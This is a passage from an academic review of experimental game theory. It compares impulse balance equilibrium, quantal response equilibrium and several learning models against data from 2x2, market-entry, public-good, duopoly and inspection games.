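Impulse balance equilibrium (IBE) and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predict where play settles, so a test on 200 rounds of data is fair only if play roughly settled within those rounds. Learning models are meant to explain how players get there, and researchers have tested several on the Bonn data.

### Change during the 200 rounds

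Selten and Chmura compared the first hundred rounds with the second hundred. IBE fitted equally well in both halves, while the other four concepts fitted better in the second, though Nash equilibrium still came last. The QRE result used the faulty λ of 8.84, so it shows only that play moved closer to a point near the Nash equilibrium.

For each game, Selten and Chmura also looked at the smallest convex area that contains all five predictions. In game 4, average behaviour was inside this area in both halves. In the other eleven games, it was outside during the first half. By the second half, it had moved inside in four of these games and closer in the other seven. Play was therefore still changing, in the general direction of the theories' predictions. However, the groups did not become more alike, and the variance between them was slightly but not significantly larger in the second half.

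Selten and Chmura conclude that one cannot know whether play had become stationary, but "the evidence conveys the impression that one comes near to it". Their data do not show convergence to any particular concept.

Averages over a hundred rounds can also hide regular movement, because play may keep following the cycle of best replies. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games*, looked for such cycles in the Bonn data. They recorded how many of the four people in each role chose each strategy in every round. They then counted how often a group's path circled the Nash equilibrium, subtracting turns in one direction from turns in the other.

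On average, the groups made between 1.3 (game 7) and 12 (game 11) net turns, always in the direction that evolutionary models predict. The result was statistically significant in every game except game 9. Neither the number of turns nor their size changed significantly from the first half to the second, so there is no sign that the cycles were dying out.

Stationary concepts can still apply when play keeps circling, because a group's average can be stable. But the equations for IBE and QRE treat the odds each player faces as fixed, and in Bonn those odds kept shifting.

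### Impulse-matching learning

Chmura and colleagues turned the idea behind IBE into a learning rule called impulse-matching learning. After each round, a player looks at what both strategies would have earned against the opponent's actual choice and receives an impulse toward the better one. The size of the impulse is the difference between the two payoffs in the transformed game, where losses count double. For player 1 in round t, the impulse toward Up is

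r_U(t) = max(0, transformed payoff of Up − transformed payoff of Down).

The player adds it to a running total,

R_U(t + 1) = R_U(t) + r_U(t),

and keeps a similar total, R_D, for Down. The probability of choosing Up is Up's share of the two totals:

p_U(t) = R_U(t) / (R_U(t) + R_D(t)).

Until both totals are above zero, the player chooses each strategy half the time.

In game 3, player 1 receives an impulse of 0.5 toward Up whenever the opponent chooses Left, and 8.5 toward Down whenever the opponent chooses Right. Suppose the first six opponents choose Left, Left, Right, Left, Left and Right.

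| Round | Opponent's choice | Total for Up | Total for Down | Next p_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | Right | 1.0 | 8.5 | 0.105 |
| 4 | Left | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.150 |
| 5 | Left | 2.0 | 8.5 | 0.190 |
| 6 | Right | 2.0 | 17.0 | 0.105 |

Each round changes p_U less as the totals grow. After 80 Lefts and 20 Rights, the totals are 40 and 170, and another Right lowers p_U only from 0.190 to 0.183.

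The table does not include the player's own choices. A player who correctly chose Down against Right still receives the impulse of 8.5 toward Down, despite having nothing to regret. In IBE, that player would receive no impulse.

Despite this difference, the rule settles at the IBE. If opponents choose Left with a long-run frequency of q_L, the total for Up grows by q_L · c*_L per round on average, and the total for Down by q_R · c*_R. Since the probabilities are proportional to the totals,

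p_U / p_D = (q_L · c*_L) / (q_R · c*_R).

Multiplying out gives p_U · q_R · c*_R = p_D · q_L · c*_L, which is player 1's balance equation in IBE. Player 2's equation follows the same way. The two concepts therefore have the same stationary point in every completely mixed 2x2 game, but Chmura and colleagues note that this need not hold in other games.

### Why the more literal rule fails

Impulse-balance learning, a more literal version of IBE, counts an impulse only when the player chose the worse strategy. Chmura and colleagues mistakenly write that it has the same stationary points as IBE in 2x2 games. At the IBE, a player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal, so both totals would grow at the same rate and the rule would push the player toward choosing each strategy half the time.

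To find where the rule does settle, note that the total for Up now grows by p_D · q_L · c*_L per round and the total for Down by p_U · q_R · c*_R. Setting p_U/p_D equal to the ratio of these amounts gives

(p_U / p_D)² = (q_L · c*_L) / (q_R · c*_R).

These odds are the square root of the odds under impulse matching for the same q_L, so they are closer to even. Together with the corresponding equation for player 2, this gives a stationary point of (0.227, 0.594) in game 3, compared with (0.161, 0.765) for IBE.

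Simulations confirm this calculation. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2008), in an earlier working paper also titled *Learning in experimental 2 x 2 games*, report average frequencies of 0.227 and 0.594 for populations that follow the rule in game 3. Over all twelve games, the average squared distance between the rule's simulated frequencies and the observed ones is about 0.024, slightly below Nash equilibrium's 0.026 and far above IBE's 0.0036. Because the rule doesn't lead to IBE, its failure is not evidence against IBE.

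### Simulated populations

The 2012 study compared impulse-matching learning with three other rules:

- In action-sampling learning, a player samples and replies as in action-sampling equilibrium, using the opponents' choices so far.
- In reinforcement learning, a player adds up what each strategy has earned when chosen, and chooses each in proportion to its total.
- In self-tuning EWA (experience-weighted attraction), a player gives each strategy a score based on past payoffs. The chosen strategy is credited with its full payoff, and the other with half of what it would have paid, provided that this was at least as much as the player earned. The rule gives less weight to old experience when opponents' recent behaviour is surprising, and turns the scores into choices with a logit formula.

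For each rule and game, Chmura and colleagues ran 500 simulations in which eight artificial players all followed the same rule for 200 rounds. Here are the average frequencies in game 3, where IBE predicts (0.161, 0.765).

| Game 3 | p_U | q_L |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.163 | 0.793 |
| Impulse-matching | 0.157 | 0.770 |
| Action-sampling, sample size 12 | 0.211 | 0.763 |
| Reinforcement | 0.128 | 0.503 |
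| Self-tuning EWA | 0.492 | 0.541 |

Impulse-matching learning came closest to the data across all twelve games, with a mean squared distance of about 0.0045, followed by action-sampling learning with 0.0047. The distance for self-tuning EWA was about 0.081, and reinforcement learning did slightly worse. As with the stationary concepts, action sampling did better in constant-sum games and impulse matching did better in non-constant-sum games.

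Chmura and colleagues also report that the two best learning rules beat every stationary concept. However, they compared the simulations only with the average behaviour in each game, whereas the published distances for the stationary concepts also include the differences between real groups. Measured against the averages alone, the mean simulated frequencies of impulse-matching learning have an error of 0.0037, nearly the same as IBE's 0.0036. The simulations show that a simple process can reach IBE's predictions within 200 rounds, but they do not improve on those predictions.

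Reinforcement learning eventually converges to Nash equilibrium in constant-sum 2x2 games. In game 3, that equilibrium is (0.273, 0.909), but the simulated populations were far from it over 200 rounds. The point a learning rule converges to in the long run may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in an experiment of ordinary length.

### Predicting individual choices

The second test used real histories. For each of the 864 participants, Chmura and colleagues calculated the probability that each rule gave to the person's actual choice in every round, based on what had happened to that person so far. If that probability is p, the score for the round is

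1 − 2(1 − p)².

A confident prediction scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and a prediction of 50 percent scores 0.5. Self-tuning EWA had the highest average score, 0.637. Impulse-matching learning came second, followed by reinforcement and action-sampling learning. All four beat random guessing. Impulse-balance learning and payoff-sampling learning, a rule based on payoff-sampling equilibrium, did worse than guessing.

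A harder benchmark used the observed average frequencies as its prediction in every round. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse-matching learning significantly outperformed it. The averages imply a score of about 0.60 for this benchmark, the most a stationary concept could achieve with one prediction for each role in a game. By the same calculation, IBE would score just under 0.60 and Nash equilibrium about 0.58. Even the best learning rule therefore improves only slightly on a good stationary prediction.

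Chmura and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that the two rules adjust correctly over time. That may be part of the explanation, but the rules also use each person's history, so they can capture lasting differences between people or groups that a single average leaves out.

People also repeated their choice from the previous round 74 percent of the time, and did so more often as the session went on. A rule that always predicts repetition would still score only 0.48, because it gives repetition a probability of 1 even in rounds where people switch. The 2008 working paper ranked this rule above all the learning models, but the 2012 study ranked it last, which is consistent with the 74 percent figure.

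The learning rules rank differently in the two tests. Self-tuning EWA was the best predictor for 47 percent of participants and impulse-matching learning for 23 percent, but populations of only self-tuning EWA players chose almost at random in every game. Chmura and colleagues suggest that the artificial players start with random choices and then learn from one another's uninformative histories. In the individual test, the rule learns from real opponents. Its estimated parameter was 0.28 for populations and 0.44 for individuals, and the best sample size for action sampling was 12 for populations and 6 for individuals.

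IBE's accuracy in predicting average play is weak evidence that individuals balance or match impulses, because a population can produce those averages even if another rule better describes most of its members.

### One-shot games

People who play a game only once have no previous round to learn from. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of play on a much larger scale than earlier experiments. The researchers generated 1,208 different 2x2 games and collected 93,460 choices online from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents and received no feedback until the end.

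Zhu and colleagues measured each model's "completeness", which is its accuracy on a scale from 0 percent for random play to 100 percent for a neural network trained on the same kind of data. Nash equilibrium reached 22 percent. The QRE figures come from the preprint of the same title by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024). In the table, a "level-1" player assumes that the opponent chooses at random.

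| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| QRE | 76.5% |
| QRE with risk aversion | 78% |
| QRE with risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| The same model, with noise that varies by game | 95% |
| Level-1 with noisy choices | 77.5% |
| Level-1 with noisy choices and risk aversion | 82% |

Noisy choice clearly matters in one-shot play, but QRE's equilibrium assumption adds little. A model in which players ignore the opponent's incentives does slightly better than standard QRE. The large gain in the third row comes from letting players be wrong about how noisy their opponents are, which drops the assumption of accurate beliefs that makes QRE an equilibrium.

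The gain from letting noise vary by game is relevant to the dispute over whether a single λ should fit every game. In their preprint, Zhu and colleagues built an index of game complexity from features such as the number of reasoning steps, the variance of payoffs and the inequality between players. They report that these features explain about a third of the variation in estimated noise. People also took longer over games with a higher index, and in a second experiment with 500 new games, they felt less certain about their choices when the index was higher. These correlations were modest, between 0.21 and 0.24, but they support the view that people's choices are noisier in some games than in others.

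The study can't settle the comparison between QRE and IBE because Zhu and colleagues left out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, including all completely mixed games. IBE also has no clear meaning in one-shot play, since an impulse comes from seeing what the other strategy would have earned.

One can still put the payoffs of a one-shot game into the IBE formula. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game with a payoff of 320, it gives (0.726, 0.274), while the students' frequencies were (0.96, 0.16). With a payoff of 44, it gives (0.240, 0.760), while the students' frequencies were (0.08, 0.80). The formula predicts the direction of player 1's reaction correctly but greatly understates its size. Logit QRE has a similar problem in the first game, where no single λ makes player 1 choose Up more than about 85 percent of the time. Level-1 reasoning, which assumes a random opponent,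 explains player 1 better. Under that assumption, Up earns 180 cents on average and Down 60 in the first game, while in the second Up earns 42 and Down 60. But it doesn't explain player 2, who would expect 60 cents from either strategy yet mostly chose the better reply to what player 1 did.

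## Comparisons in games with more players or strategies

After the 2011 correction, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and impulse balance equilibrium (IBE) predict average play in the Bonn 2x2 games about equally well. Experiments with larger games can test whether a λ near 1 in QRE and a double weight on losses in IBE also predict play well there. Few experiments compare the two concepts directly in such games. In the two main ones, researchers estimated the weight on impulses or left it open, so neither tests IBE in its parameter-free form.

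### Market entry with ten players

In *Relaxing the symmetry assumption in participation games* (Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou, 2023), 240 students in Spain played market-entry games in fixed groups of ten for 150 rounds. In each round, they chose whether to enter a market. Staying out paid a fixed amount, H. In the simplest version, entering paid a larger amount, G, if at most six people entered, and nothing otherwise. Participants then learned how many people had stayed out, so they could work out what the other choice would have earned.

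Suppose everyone enters with the same probability p, and let F be the probability that at most five of the other nine enter. Entering earns G · F on average, so in the mixed Nash equilibrium p is the value at which G · F = H. The logit QRE satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[G · F − H])).

Applying the 2x2 balance equation to this game gives

(1 − p) · F · (G − H) = p · (1 − F) · w · H.

The left side is the expected impulse toward entering, which comes from staying out when there was room in the market. The right side is the expected impulse toward staying out, which comes from entering an overcrowded market. Staying out guarantees H, so earning nothing counts as a loss of H. As before, w = 2 gives IBE and w = 1 gives losses no extra weight.

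The published Nash probabilities imply that G was three times H in the high-payoff sessions and twice H in the low-payoff sessions. These ratios are enough to calculate each concept's prediction. The QRE column uses the λ whose prediction exactly matches the high-payoff average.

| Probability of entry | Observed | Nash | QRE | IBE, w = 2 | IBE, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High payoff | 0.652 | 0.673 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.625 |
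| Low payoff | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.589 | 0.527 | 0.576 |

Nash equilibrium predicts behavior well in this game, and no single value of λ makes QRE noticeably more accurate across both rows. IBE with its usual loss weight underpredicts entry by about 8 percentage points in one row and 10 in the other. To match the data, the loss weight w would have to be about 0.7 in the high-payoff sessions and 0.5 in the low-payoff sessions. The double weight on losses that IBE needs in the Bonn games makes its predictions worse here.

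QRE has a different problem in the low-payoff sessions. When people enter more often than in the Nash equilibrium, entering pays less than staying out. If everyone follows the same regular response rule, they should enter less than half the time, but people entered 62 percent of the time.

### What the estimated parameters mean

Kirman and colleagues did not fix the weight at 2. They estimated a weight κ (kappa) from a different equation, which for this game is

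p · F · G = (1 − p) · (1 − F) · κ · H.

This equation multiplies the impulse toward entry by the probability of having entered, whereas in the 2x2 equation that impulse arises only after staying out. It also counts the whole payoff from the better choice instead of the amount missed. The κ estimates of 3.5 and 2.8 describe the same behaviour as w values of 0.7 and 0.5, and they are not comparable with the usual loss weight of 2. The study's findings about IBE apply to this modified rule.

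Each model has one free parameter and one average entry rate to explain, so it can match any rate within its range exactly. Kirman and colleagues therefore compared the models by how similar their parameter estimates were across sessions with the same payoffs, rather than by fit, and found that the impulse rule did much better. In one low-payoff version, κ ranged from 2.3 to 2.9 across four sessions, while λ ranged from −4.9 to 302.6.

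Most of that contrast comes from the formula for λ, which is

λ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (expected payoff from entering − H).

Near the Nash equilibrium, the denominator in the formula for λ is close to zero, so small differences in behaviour produce very large differences in λ. The estimate of 302.6 came from a session in which people entered 62.8 percent of the time, the same as the Nash rate to three decimal places. In another session they entered 63.4 percent of the time, slightly above the Nash rate, and λ became negative, which is impossible under the theory. With the formula for κ, similar entry rates always give similar estimates. The stability of κ is therefore weak evidence that people balance impulses.

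### Letting people differ

The averages do not show the large differences between people in the same session. To allow for them, Kirman and colleagues wrote a separate equation for each of the ten players, using that player's entry rate and those of the other nine. A single λ or κ cannot normally satisfy all ten equations exactly, so they tested whether the mismatch was larger than chance would produce. If it was, they sorted the players into two, three or four clusters with similar entry rates and gave each cluster its own parameter.

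| Result in 24 sessions | QRE | Modified impulse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with one parameter for everyone | 8 | 0 |
| Passed with two to four clusters | 12 | 14 |
| Failed even with four clusters | 4 | 10 |

QRE passed more often than the impulse rule. In the last 75 rounds, it passed in every session, while the impulse rule failed in six. But many of the QRE estimates were uninformative. In 8 of the 12 sessions where QRE needed clusters, at least two clusters had statistically indistinguishable values of λ. The same was true of κ in only 2 of 14 sessions. In the sessions QRE passed, about half of its estimates were also indistinguishable from zero or had the wrong sign, compared with 10 to 22 percent for the impulse rule.

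Kirman and colleagues conclude that IBE accommodates differences between people better than QRE, but the results support only the narrower claim that the modified rule gives more precise estimates in the sessions where it passes. The rule fails in more sessions, and its individual estimates are hard to interpret. Kirman and colleagues take values of κ above 10 as a sign of people who rarely enter, but in their equation a player with a larger κ enters more often if the others' behaviour stays the same.

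### Paying for a shared project

Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Efficiency in a forced contribution threshold public good game*, compared QRE and impulse balance in a game about funding a shared project. Each player has 6 points and decides whether to contribute them. If enough people contribute, everyone receives V, including those who did not volunteer. If too few do, the contributors lose their 6 points and the others keep theirs.

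This game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium in which everyone contributes, another in which nobody does, and a mixed one in between. The theories therefore have to predict which equilibrium people reach. For QRE, Cartwright and Stepanova followed the path of predictions from random choice to its limit as λ goes to infinity. For impulse balance, they assumed people reach full contribution whenever it is stable, meaning that impulses push players back toward it after a small deviation.

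To see when it is stable, suppose that n players need t contributions and nearly everyone contributes. When the project does fail, it is usually one contribution short. The n − t + 1 people who held back could then each have gained V − 6 by contributing, while the t − 1 contributors each wasted 6 points. Full contribution is stable if

(n − t + 1) · (V − 6) > w · (t − 1) · 6,

where w is the weight on a wasted contribution.

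| Players | Contributions needed | V | QRE prediction | Impulse balance predicts success if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 7 | Failure | w < 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | Success | w < 1.75 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | Failure | w < 0.125 |
| 7 | 5 | 13 | Failure | w < 0.875 |

According to the *Data set for Cartwright and Stepanova (2017)*, 155 people took part in nine experimental sessions covering the four games. Cartwright and Stepanova report that impulse balance predicted best, but acknowledge that its success depends on w, whose value the theory does not specify. Earlier studies had estimated w at between 0.3 and 1. For most of that range, the predictions of impulse balance and QRE disagree only for the last game, so the comparison depends heavily on one set of payoffs.

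The double weight from the 2x2 games would not have worked. Not contributing guarantees 6 points, so w would be 2 and IBE would predict failure in all four games, including the one where even QRE predicts success. The experiment supports the idea of balancing impulses, but not the parameter-free version that did well in Bonn.

Two other studies do not clearly favour either concept. In 2014, Siegfried Berninghaus, Thomas Neumann and Bodo Vogt applied stationary concepts to learning in networks, and Cartwright and Stepanova cite their work as finding no strong difference in predictive power between impulse balance and QRE. In the three-player game that Neugebauer and colleagues studied, QRE with shrinking errors leads to the same equilibrium as their impulse-based adjustment rule, but long-run play did not settle there.

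### Entering an occupied market

Other studies of larger games compare impulse balance with Nash equilibrium but not with QRE. In an early example from 2005, Judith Avrahami, Werner Güth and Yaakov Kareev applied impulse balance to 2x2 games and to games with three players and two strategies each. According to *Generalized Impulse Balance* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2013), impulse balance predicted behaviour better than the mixed Nash equilibrium.

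Goerg and Selten (2007), in *Experimental Investigation of a Cyclic Duopoly Game*, tested the idea in a market where a new firm decides each period whether to enter, and a firm that enters stays for two periods. Staying out pays 5 in total. A firm in the market earns 10 in a period when it is alone and 2 when it has a competitor. A firm that enters an occupied market therefore earns 4 in total if the next firm also enters and 12 if it does not.

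If firms enter an occupied market with probability p, entering earns 12 − 8p on average. This equals 5 when p is 0.875, which is the mixed Nash prediction. For impulse balance, a firm that enters and is followed by another earns 4, so it has an impulse of 1 toward staying out. A firm that stays out never learns what the next firm would have done. Goerg and Selten assume that players imagine the next firm's choice, and that they imagine it entering with the same probability p. If they imagine it staying out, they feel an impulse of 12 − 5 = 7 toward entering. The balance equation is

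p² · 1 = (1 − p)² · 7,

which gives p = 0.726.

In the experiment, eleven groups of six people entered occupied markets 74.1 percent of the time on average. The mean squared distance was 0.0019 for payoff-sampling equilibrium, whose sample size was fitted to the data, 0.0020 for impulse balance, and 0.0197 for Nash. In a later comparison that added a second game, payoff sampling again came first, followed by impulse balance and then Nash.

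Goerg and Selten did not count losses double in this game. They argued that entering also provides information, which cancels one of the two reasons to regret a loss. This is plausible, but it means that the weight on losses changed with the game. The usual double weight would have lowered the prediction from 0.726 to 0.652, which is still closer to the average than the Nash prediction but much less accurate.

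QRE would also have beaten Nash easily. Its equation for this game is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(7 − 8p))).

With the λ of 1.05 from the Bonn 2x2 games, QRE predicts 0.746, slightly closer to the average than impulse balance. A point was worth less money here than in those games, and adjusting λ for this gives 0.707. Neither prediction uses the duopoly data, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer impulse balance to QRE.

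The groups may also have been moving away from any symmetric prediction. The game has pure-strategy equilibria in which firms that decide in odd periods always enter an occupied market and those that decide in even periods never do, or vice versa. The gap between the two sets of firms grew in eight of the eleven groups, and Goerg and Selten accept that this casts some doubt on their comparison.

### Three strategies each

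Chmura and colleagues extended impulse balance to games with more than two strategies by making choice probabilities proportional to average impulses, as in their impulse-matching learning rule. For each opponent choice, the impulse toward a strategy is its payoff minus the lowest payoff the player could get against that choice. The average weights these impulses by how often the opponent makes each choice. With two strategies, this gives the 2x2 balance equation without the extra weight on losses.

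They tested the rule on 26 versions of a game in which a poacher chooses one of three ponds to fish in and a bailiff chooses one to guard. The bailiff earns 1 for choosing the poacher's pond and nothing otherwise. The poacher earns the value of the pond, or nothing if caught. The loss weight would make no difference here, because every strategy can earn zero.

The bailiff's impulse toward a pond equals the probability that the poacher goes there, so the rule predicts the same frequencies for both players. In one version, the ponds were worth 84, 28 and 24.

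| Predicted probability | Pond worth 84 | Pond worth 28 | Pond worth 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, bailiff | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Nash, poacher | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Generalised impulse balance, both players | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The experiment took place in Shanghai with 1,246 students. Twelve groups of eight played each version for 200 rounds. Generalised impulse balance was closer to the data than Nash in all 26 versions, and the difference was significant at the 10 percent level in 24. Its mean squared distance from the data, summed over all six choice frequencies, was 0.126, compared with 0.281 for Nash.

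Even so, many of its predictions were poor. The distance was below 0.03 in 13 versions but above 0.1 in 11. A distance above 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of at least 13 percentage points per frequency. Some of this error may reflect differences between groups, which no single prediction can capture.

Chmura and colleagues did not test QRE, but QRE shares the main features that distinguish their rule, generalised impulse balance, from Nash equilibrium. In 14 versions of the game, Nash equilibrium predicts that nobody ever chooses the least valuable pond, while QRE and generalised impulse balance both give it a positive probability. In the other 12, Nash equilibrium predicts that the poacher visits all three ponds equally often, while generalised impulse balance and any regular QRE predict more visits to the more valuable ponds. In a regular QRE, if the poacher visited a more valuable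 pond no more often than a less valuable one, the bailiff would guard it no more often either. The more valuable pond would then give the poacher a higher expected payoff, so the poacher would visit it more often, contradicting the assumption.
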